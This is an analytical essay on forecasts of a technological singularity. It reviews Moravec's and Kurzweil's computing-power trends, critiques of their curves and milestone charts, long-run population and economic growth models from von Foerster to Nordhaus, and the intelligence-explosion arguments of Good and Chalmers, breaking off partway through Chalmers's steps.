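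In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) calculated how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards, to see whether the trend was older than the chip. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators brought a thousandfold gain by 1940, and electronic machines brought another millionfold gain by 1980. The doubling time fell from two years after the war to eighteen months in the 1980s and about twelve months in the late 1990s. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 machines and found a similar trend. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and a sixth technology to take over.

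Moravec answered engineers who thought chips would soon stop shrinking by pointing to earlier warnings that had proved wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about three micrometres, experienced engineers had published many articles explaining why they could hardly shrink further. Progress then sped up, partly because research laboratories already had solutions. This is a fair reason to distrust the next such warning, but it doesn't show that every warning will be wrong.

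### How much computing is a brain?

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, a part of the nervous system whose function people understand fairly well. The retina's output fibers carry about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

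He checked the figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little. His later account, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), shows how much the estimate depends on the method. In the 1970s he counted switching operations and got 10<sup>12</sup>. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>, and in the 1990s he scaled up by volume and got 10<sup>14</sup>.

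Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, because Kurzweil counted the activity of every connection, while Moravec estimated the computing power an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods and judged 10<sup>15</sup> more likely than not to be enough, with large uncertainty in both directions.

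Kurzweil replied that even an error of several powers of ten would move his dates by only a few years. An error by a factor of 200 would move them by less than eight years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, but by nineteen if it doubles every two and a half years. Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power are therefore unimportant only if the doubling stays fast.

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and that machines cheap enough for everyday robots would match it in the 2020s. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used similar estimates to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as one human brain in about 2023 (2020 elsewhere in the same essay) and as much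 as all human brains together in about 2049.

Anyone can now check the first of these crossings against Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which launched in January 2025 at $999. It does about 56 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations a second or, by Nvidia's count, 1,800 trillion at the lowest precision. The first figure is a little over half of Moravec's estimate for the brain and the second is eighteen times that estimate, so his forecast was about right. Even the second figure is less than a tenth of Kurzweil's estimate.

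### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his law on feedback, in which an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next. DNA allowed faster biological experiments, for example, and computer-aided design allows faster design of computers. The pace of the process therefore rises exponentially. People also put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, which adds a second layer of exponential growth. Progress with any one method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new method then takes over.

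Kurzweil thinks the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and from this he concludes that the twenty-first century will see 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade progresses at the rate reached by its end, the first brings 20 years' worth, the second 40, the third 80, and all ten together about 20,000. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is closer to 15,000.

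In his model of computing, V is computing power per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = bV. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth.

But his chart bends upwards, so he adds N, the amount of money people spend on computing, and lets N grow exponentially too. Knowledge then grows according to dW/dt = bNV = abNW. Its growth rate, abN, is no longer constant and itself rises exponentially, which makes W and V double-exponential. Kurzweil's algebra slips at this point. The solution he prints has the form A(B<sup>Ct</sup>)<sup>Dt</sup>, which simplifies to AB<sup>CDt²</sup>, and the growth rate of that curve rises only in a straight line. The equations he started with do give the double exponential he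 wanted. So does the formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data:

log<sub>10</sub> (calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

In this formula the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. The formula has three adjustable numbers and the data form a single gentle curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism behind the formula. The second assumption, that each new piece of knowledge is no harder to find than the last, is also doubtful, because chip companies have had to pay for far more research to keep Moore's law going.

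Kurzweil's formula has predicted poorly since he published it. For 2025 it gives about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second for $1,000, nearly thirty times Nvidia's highest figure. That figure is the right comparison because he assumed the simple, low-precision calculations that neural networks need.

In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess objects that Kurzweil's law soon becomes absurd. On Kurzweil's account, he writes, the twentieth century's achievements amount to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the process doubles again in fourteen years, then in seven, "and so on". If each interval were half the one before, the intervals would total 28 years and end in 2028. But Kurzweil's rule doesn't require the halving to continue. When the rate doubles each decade, successive blocks of twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years.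 These intervals shrink more and more slowly, and they don't converge on any date.

### Ceilings and knees

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis is the most persistent critic of Kurzweil's exponential curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve and never stays exponential. The rate of growth on a logistic curve depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much room remains. His example is cumulative American oil production, which closely fitted an exponential curve from 1859 to 1951 and then fell further and further below it.

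Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee" of the curve, where slow growth suddenly turns steep. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter correctly point out that an exponential has no knee. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves whenever someone changes the scale of the vertical axis. Kurzweil can still say that a technology begins to matter to people at some level of performance, but that level depends on what people need rather than on the curve.

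Modis also uses the knee to estimate how much growth remains. A logistic curve is visibly below its matching exponential, by about 15 per cent, once it has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. He takes 13 per cent as the latest possible knee and 7 per cent as the earliest in his examples, and concludes that a trend at its knee can still grow by between seven and fourteen times its present level, which would be far too little for a singularity.

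This method works only if the trend is already near the bend, because earlier data don't show how far away the ceiling is. Modis fitted a curve to Moore's law that levelled off by the late 2020s, at most eight times above the level of about 2012. A 2012 Intel processor had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M1 Max, in 2021, had 57 billion on one chip, which is eighteen times as many, or a doubling roughly every two years. His fits to other trends were also unreliable. He put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, but well over 90 per cent now use it. His fits to world population over two different periods gave ceilings of around ten billion and 1.75 trillion people.

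Kurzweil accepts that each technology has its own S-curve, but says that a chain of technologies can keep overall growth exponential until intelligence has filled the universe. Modis replies that the chain also follows an S-curve, and that the smaller curves within it become shorter as it nears its limit. Each is right to accept that the other's pattern can occur. Computing has switched technologies since they wrote, though not in the way Kurzweil expected. Processor clock speeds rose little after about 2004, and engineers turned to silicon chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Kurzweil's favourite candidate, carbon nanotube circuits, is still a laboratory product.

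### Who picks the milestones?

Kurzweil's widest chart plots events from the whole history of life and technology, such as the first cells, the first humans, writing and the computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks towards zero at the present.

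The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. The history of life contains an enormous number of changes, and anyone who lists a few of them will naturally choose more from recent eras. Kurzweil had already answered this in his 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which also fell roughly on a straight line. This shows that he did not invent the pattern himself, but fifteen educated people of the twentieth century may all share a bias towards their own time.

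Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued more fundamentally on his website The Technium that, because of its axes, a chart of this kind would converge on the date it was drawn, whenever that was. Suppose the gap after each remembered event is about a third of the time from that event to the present. An event 900 years ago is then followed by one 600 years ago, then 400, then about 267. The gaps shrink towards zero at the date of drawing, whether that is 1800 or 2005, so fading memory alone would produce the line. Modis raised the same worry about his own milestones in 2012, but he now thinks that events of the very highest importance survive in memory (*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

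Modis (2024) explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that Kurzweil's chart used the data behind 28 milestones, which Modis had assembled from thirteen sources in 2002. To test the chart, Modis treats the milestones as equally important and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the wait until the next one, so a shorter wait means a larger addition. He then fits an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the data. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve predicted none until 2033. Modis had counted no new milestones by September 2021, when he gave the talk on which the paper is based.

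This does not refute exponential growth over time, because Modis's curve is exponential in the number of the milestone. Each milestone adds roughly twice as much complexity as the one before, so each wait is about half the last, and all the waits after 2009 add up to only twelve years. The curve he refuted therefore has infinitely many milestones by about the end of 2021, which Kurzweil never predicted. A rate of progress that doubles every decade grows much more slowly, and Kurzweil's date for the singularity was 2045.

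The count of zero was also Modis's own judgement, and a different judge might have included the smartphone or gene editing. He has since changed the list, and now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable with the internet, ten years ahead of his logistic forecast. The revised Modis study uses 128 milestones, 25 of them supplied by ChatGPT, and puts the next great one at about 2050 to 2052, after which complexity should accumulate more and more slowly. But his fitted curve rises through every milestone for which he has a measurement, and the decline appears only in the forecast.

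In 2005, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, calculated that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. He counted the innovations in each period from a published history of science and technology and divided by the world's population. Kurzweil rightly called Huebner's list arbitrary, but Myers made the same criticism of Kurzweil's list. A better reply is that innovations per person can fall while the total rises, if population grows faster than the number of innovations. The total matters more for whether technology is speeding up, but Huebner's result is evidence against the idea that each generation of inventors finds the next step easier.

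### Computing power and intelligence

Even if the chart of computing power is accurate, more calculation may not produce more intelligence. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had believed since the early days that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

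Chapter 3 of Moravec's 1998 book, which he put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, begins with the claim that growing computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. He had some evidence for this. In his experience, 1 MIPS was enough for a machine to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow patches of grey as a cruise missile does, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that read print or recognised speech also improved when researchers got faster machines. In a March 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked why, if computing power per researcher drives progress, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest.

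Moravec had argued that nobody would use a supercomputer for AI, because a rare machine costing twenty million dollars had better uses than imitating one human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. He was wrong about this, as AI companies now train single models on machines that cost billions of dollars, and it is perhaps the most important thing that he and his critics missed. But he correctly expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge sets of examples, and ordinary machines to run copies of the result.

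Kurzweil agreed with Pinker that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the missing software would come mainly from the brain, which tiny robots in the blood vessels would scan in detail by about 2030. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing collecting biological data with gaining insight. The critics were right on this point, since no AI company built its models by copying a scanned brain. Kurzweil came closer to what happened when he suggested in the same essay that computers would learn by reading the world's books and magazines.

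Researchers succeeded by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the error of such networks falls as computing power grows. When data and network size increased to match, a tenfold rise in computing power cut the error by about a tenth, and this pattern held across a more than ten-millionfold increase. The gain from each tenfold rise was small, but networks with lower error could translate, write programs and answer examination questions without a separate design for each task. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the same year Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be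 the human 73 per cent of the time.

A weaker form of Pinker's remark still holds, because the network designs, the training methods and the text all mattered too. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach the same result about every eight months. But few people who dismissed raw computing power in 2008 expected companies to achieve so much by running one general method on a larger scale.

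### Where computing stands now

The most important trend for AI is the growth in computing power used to train leading models, which has become faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated in 2024 that this computing power had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months. Hardware improvements provided only about 30 per cent more calculation per dollar each year. Much of the difference came from higher spending, the N in Kurzweil's equations. Epoch found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, one run would cost a trillion dollars by about 2035, so spending growth has to slow down.

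The price of using a model of given ability has fallen faster still. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of models that match GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. Epoch found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this, and most of it comes from newer, smaller models that do as well as older, larger ones.

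Electricity and chip supply are now the most likely limits on growth in computing power. The International Energy Agency calculated in 2025 that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. In a joint study the same year, Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that a single training run might draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch named advanced packaging and fast memory as the main constraints on chip supply, but still thought that companies could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 by the end of the decade.

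### The record of the forecasts

People have used this argument to predict dates for sixty years, so it has a track record. Moravec's predictions begin with the 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which held that electronics could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains in ten years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, notes that Kurzweil still predicts a machine that can do whatever a human can in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

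Three newer forecasts are useful for comparison, though their targets differ. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined answers gave even odds that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. At the end of 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave even odds that the first general AI system would arrive by about 2031. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The group has since revised its dates.

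| Forecast | What it predicted | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1960s | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | Wrong |
| *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, 1978 | Human equivalence perhaps within the next decade | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the power of a brain (10<sup>13</sup>) by 2010, and human-level intelligence with it | Hardware early, by about 2002; intelligence wrong |
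| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years; he would be surprised if it came after 2030 | Thirty years passed without it; 2030 still open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Brain-scale hardware (10<sup>14</sup>) in cheap machines in the 2020s | About right |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Brain-scale hardware (10<sup>16</sup>) for $1,000 by about 2020; Turing test by 2029; singularity in 2045 | Hardware wrong; short Turing tests passed early; 2045 open |
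| Kurzweil, 2024 | 2029 and 2045 again | Open |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Even odds of machines better at every task by 2047 | Open |
| Metaculus, end of 2024 | Even odds of a general AI system by about 2031 | Open |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | A scenario with superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Open; dates since revised |

Forecasts of hardware have been more accurate than forecasts of intelligence, and Moravec's have been more accurate than Kurzweil's. Moravec's dates moved from the 1980s to the 2020s while he was still revising his estimate of the brain's computing power, but from the mid-1980s he consistently predicted affordable hardware by 2020 or 2030. People who expected intelligence to arrive with the hardware were wrong in 2010, and cheap machines on Moravec's scale have not produced it by themselves either. The most capable models come from spending on training that none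 of these forecasters allowed for.

Kurzweil's later hardware dates already look doubtful. His 2001 essay predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of all human brains by 2049. To meet that date, calculation per dollar would have to double about every eight months from the level of Nvidia's 2025 card. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, it would not reach the predicted level until about 2120. AI companies may not need hardware that cheap, since they can buy more of it and use it more efficiently, but the forecast would then depend on their budgets and algorithms, which Kurzweil's chart does not measure.

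## The argument from the long history of population and economic growth

A second argument extrapolates from the history of population and economic output, without considering computers. For most of history, the more people there were, the faster their number grew, and economic output behaved similarly. A curve with that property can reach infinity on a definite date. In 1960 three researchers calculated that date for world population as Friday 13 November 2026, which is about five weeks away as of early October. The forecast has failed, but the reason it failed is central to a more serious claim, that machines could restart the kind of growth that ended in the 1960s.

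### Doomsday on a Friday

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) contrasted people with creatures such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food until their numbers level off on an S-curve. They argued that people can communicate and so form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. In their view, a larger population plays this game better, so its growth rate should rise with its size.

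To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. For the start of 1960, 66.87 years remain. Raised to the power 0.99 this is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion. Because the power is so close to 1, population roughly doubles every time the remaining time halves. The last column below uses current United Nations estimates and projections.

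| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

At first, population grew faster than the formula predicted, by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s compared with the formula's rate of 1.5 per cent for 1960. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, half-way to doomsday. After that, it did not follow the formula's sharp upward turn. The predicted date had a margin of five and a half years, but that is too small to explain the gap. Even with doomsday in 2032, the formula would give about 31 billion people in 2026.

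The main reason is that birth rates fell as people grew richer. Fewer children died, schooling made each child more expensive, and more women had paid work and contraception. Women had about five children each on average in 1960 and now have a little over two. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family at just above two children, and suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one option. China's one-child policy was a harsher version, but in most countries families shrank without such drastic measures.

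The population would have fallen behind the curve before the curve's final date even if everyone had wanted large families. Kenya's population grew by nearly 4 per cent a year around 1980, which is close to the fastest natural increase any country has sustained. Growth under the formula passes 4 per cent a year in 2002. Under the formula, the population also more than doubles between the start of 2025 and the start of 2026, which would require every woman of childbearing age to have at least four babies in a year.

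The paper treats its extrapolation as fairly safe because it goes only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. The extrapolation is short in years, but not in doublings. Under the formula, population doubles about five times in the two millennia of data and infinitely many times in the next 67 years, because a hyperbola puts most of its growth at the very end, beyond the data.

Hyperbolas can still be useful. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts a hyperbola as a good model if it describes a substantial part of the path better than an equally simple alternative. By that standard, von Foerster's formula did well until the 1990s. But, as with Modis's S-curves, no one could tell from the early data where growth would stop.

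### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave a clearer mechanism than coalitions in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. He then adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that in a poor society better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones, because more children survive until food is short again. Population therefore rises in step with technology, and its growth rate is proportional to its size:

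dN/dt = cN²

Here c is a constant. The solution is N = 1/(c(T − t)), which reaches infinity at date T. This is almost exactly von Foerster's formula, with a power of 1 in place of 0.99.

Kremer combined published estimates of world population from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990. In Ord's summary, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size at the time. Kremer also tested the idea that larger populations invent more by comparing regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If the idea is right, the largest region should have pulled ahead. By 1500, technology and population density did follow the order of size, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. The test is ingenious but has only a handful of cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals worth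 domesticating.

Kremer took into account that rich people have fewer children, so his theory can explain both the long acceleration and its end. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, makes a similar argument about the whole economy. For ten thousand years, extra output led to more workers, tools and technology, which raised output further. Once birth rates fell, extra output no longer brought extra people. This would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly constant rate for about 150 years, after millennia in which the growth of world output accelerated.

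### A few great jumps

The same history can also be read as steady growth with occasional jumps. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, world output takes 1,000 years to double after the time of Christ, then about 600, 200 and 100. The doubling that ended in 1975 took only 15 years, but later ones have taken 20 or more. The early figures could be fitted with a hyperbola, or they could reflect a gradual change from farming to industry.

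Robin Hanson takes the second view. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits two million years of estimated world product with three periods of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and about every 900 under farming. The figure for industry is less certain. Hanson gives about 15 years for the last century in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, but in his model the change from farming is unfinished and the doubling time will fall to about six years.

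Each new mode therefore grew between 100 and 300 times as fast as the one before. If another mode arrives and the pattern holds, output will double every nine to fifteen days (six years divided by 250 or 150). In each earlier mode, output doubled eight or nine times before the next mode took over. World output has doubled about seven times since 1765, so by this pattern the next mode should arrive within this century. Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this, and two transitions are too few to support a stronger claim.

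His model also suggests how abrupt the change would be. The transition to farming, which largely replaced hunting, was sharper than the transition to industry, which worked alongside farming because factory workers still had to eat. A new mode that needs the old economy for power stations and mines might therefore arrive gradually at first.

Hanson's approach has the advantage that it doesn't require growth to become infinite, and a long period of steady growth doesn't count against it. But the one part that people can already check fits the evidence poorly. A doubling time of six years means growth of about 12 per cent a year, whereas the world economy now grows by roughly 3 per cent, so growth seems to have stopped accelerating well short of the full industrial rate. The model also doesn't explain what starts a new growth mode, so the only reason it gives to expect another is that others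 have happened.

### Roodman and the role of chance

Von Foerster's curve does not account for chance, though plagues, wars and inventions have plainly affected growth. David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, added chance in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In his model, growth depends on current output and on random shocks, so the model produces a range of possible futures instead of a single path. Roodman estimates from the data whether growth speeds up as output rises, and finds that over the long run it does.

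Starting from output in 2019, Roodman finds that an explosion to infinity is nearly certain, with 2047 as the median year. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the model gives an even chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. Roodman (2026) keeps the same median year in a later version of his paper.

Roodman calls infinite output implausible, but he doesn't think this discredits the model. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into a collapse. His conclusion that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than two centuries of steady growth suggest is easier to defend than the date the model predicts.

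There are two reasons to distrust the date. First, the model fits the steady growth of recent decades poorly. It treats the random shocks in each period as independent of earlier ones, so half a century without acceleration does little to make it predict more steady growth. Second, it tracks only output, so it cannot distinguish a world in which the population grows from one in which people get richer and have fewer children. The 2020 paper suggests that a model with several variables might do better.

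The other reason is the data. Roodman reports that most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what his model predicts. If the model included the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth would. Either history was smoother than the model allows or, perhaps more likely, scholars filled gaps in the ancient record with smooth guesses. Replying in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, an essay on premodern growth, someone who appears to be Roodman concedes that the figures are so bad that elaborate mathematics may teach people no more than an argument in words.

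### Nordhaus looks for warning signs

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, asks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) what an approaching singularity would look like in ordinary economic statistics. He points out that faster computers don't by themselves make the whole economy grow faster, because people can't eat electronic output and production still needs workers, energy and materials.

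The outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace these other inputs, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below one, computers' share of total spending falls as they get cheaper, and the inputs that improve slowly end up limiting growth. If it is above one, producers shift so heavily towards computers that this share rises, until nearly all production comes from information capital (such as computers and software), which also produces more of itself.

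Nordhaus simulates this with a constant workforce, technology that makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth looks fairly ordinary for decades, then exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, notes that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation, so the acceleration comes entirely from the shift towards capital. Wages also rise sharply, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

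He then applies six tests to American data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015. He counts economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year as the singularity.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Time left, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous; close to one | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed, weakly | About 100 years, give or take 20 |
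| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Failed | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed, weakly | More than 100 years |
| Official figures are hiding rapid productivity growth | Failed | – |

The sixth test addresses the claim by people in Silicon Valley that statistics miss the benefits of free apps and better phones. Nordhaus agrees that they miss some. But if unmeasured improvements in computing were transforming the economy, other industries that use computers should show unexplained productivity gains, and such gains are not widespread.

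The date in the third row is only a rough estimate. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share was about 40 per cent and rising by roughly half a percentage point a year, so it would reach that level in 2100, the year he gives in the text, though his summary table rounds the wait to a century. He also assumes that the share rises at a constant rate, which is an odd choice for a process that is supposed to accelerate. In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus still tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near, and he offered the tests as an early warning that others could repeat. His data end before the present kind of AI existed, so they are good evidence about the effects of earlier computers but weak evidence about what machines that do research might do.

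Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, used the same slowdown in productivity to argue for a gloomier view. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes the century after 1870 as special because electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed almost every part of life. Many of those changes could happen only once. Since 1970, total factor productivity, which measures how much is produced from a given amount of labor and capital, has grown at barely a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970. Computers revived its growth in the mid-1990s, but only for about ten years. On this view, the fast growth of the twentieth century was a one-time gain, and new ideas may be getting harder to find.

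Gordon's point is strong evidence against any smooth hyperbola in output, and against Kurzweil's version, because growth should have sped up during those decades. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* calculates that, if Kurzweil's law applied to the economy, American growth should have been at least 3.5 per cent in every year from about 2002. By 2024 it had exceeded that only in 2004 and 2021, and growth in 2021 was a recovery from the pandemic.

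Productivity has grown faster recently, but not nearly fast enough to change the result of Nordhaus's second test. American output per hour grew by 2 to 3 per cent in 2025, compared with about 1.5 per cent a year between the financial crisis and the pandemic. AI may have contributed, but output per hour grew about as fast during the internet boom and then slowed again. The quarterly figures for 2026 may still be revised, and a year or two of good numbers isn't enough to distinguish a temporary boost from the start of an acceleration.

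### Workers that can be copied

All this evidence comes from a world in which only people had ideas and nobody could produce more people by spending money. The best reply to the sceptics is that AI could change both. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes a past loop in which people produced technology and technology supported more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed, though machinery made up for part of the loss. If AI can turn money into researchers, Alexander suggests, the loop might restart.

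The reply fits the history well. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much below ten or twenty years would require radical changes in human fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machines can replace human labour. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a company that has trained one capable AI system can run another copy as soon as it has a free computer. In a simple 2001 model, Hanson found that once machines did most jobs, growth would rise from about 4 per cent a year to something like 40 per cent, the rate at which computing was then improving. On this reply, the failure of von Foerster's forecast is also evidence for Kremer's mechanism, since economic growth stopped accelerating when population growth did.

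However, this argument assumes that machines do all the work that leads to new technology, including experiments and construction. If people must still do a tenth of it, the pace of growth again depends on the number of people. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) partly answers this objection with a model in which growing stocks of data and capital eventually let machines replace people even in work that at first needs both. In the model, output then becomes infinite in finite time, but this assumes that data keeps making machines more productive at one task after another.

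Software can be copied at almost no cost, but each running copy needs chips and electricity, so the population of machine workers can grow only as fast as factories and power stations allow. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that energy and hardware will be plentiful enough not to limit growth, arguing that sufficient investment can get around some of the constraints. This may be reasonable over a few doublings but is much harder to believe over twenty.

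The copies must also have new ideas. Kremer could treat each person as a separate chance of an invention because people differ in what they know and notice. A million copies of one system may repeat the same mistakes and overlook the same things, and would then add much less than a million extra researchers. Companies could train the copies differently or give them different problems, but nobody knows how much of the shortfall that would close.

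Finally, the number of machine researchers depends on whether their owners expect a return from adding more. In the poor societies Kremer describes, population rose with output because more children survived, and nobody had to decide on it. Rich families could afford to raise more children than their grandparents but chose to have fewer. Companies don't face the same choice, but they will stop buying machine researchers if further discoveries earn less than they cost.

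## The argument that smarter machines would build smarter machines

Curves of computing power or economic output can suggest a date, but they don't explain why machines would go on improving once they had caught up with people. Good's argument offers an explanation based on what a sufficiently able designer could do, not on any trend.

### Good's argument in six steps

Good packed his reasoning into a few sentences. In full, with a fourth step that he left unsaid, it goes like this:

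1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same is true of every machine that follows, so there will be an intelligence explosion.

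The first five steps hold up well, provided that "better" means better at designing machines. A successor that was better only at chess would not continue the process. Step 6 is weaker, because the earlier steps don't establish how large each improvement will be. Each machine could improve on the last by a smaller amount, so that the machines kept improving forever but never became much better than the first. Good's word "unquestionably" was therefore too strong.

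### From human level to far beyond it

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, tried to make the argument more exact in *The Singularity*, a long article of 2010. In his usage, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step of his argument carries the proviso "absent defeaters":

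1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
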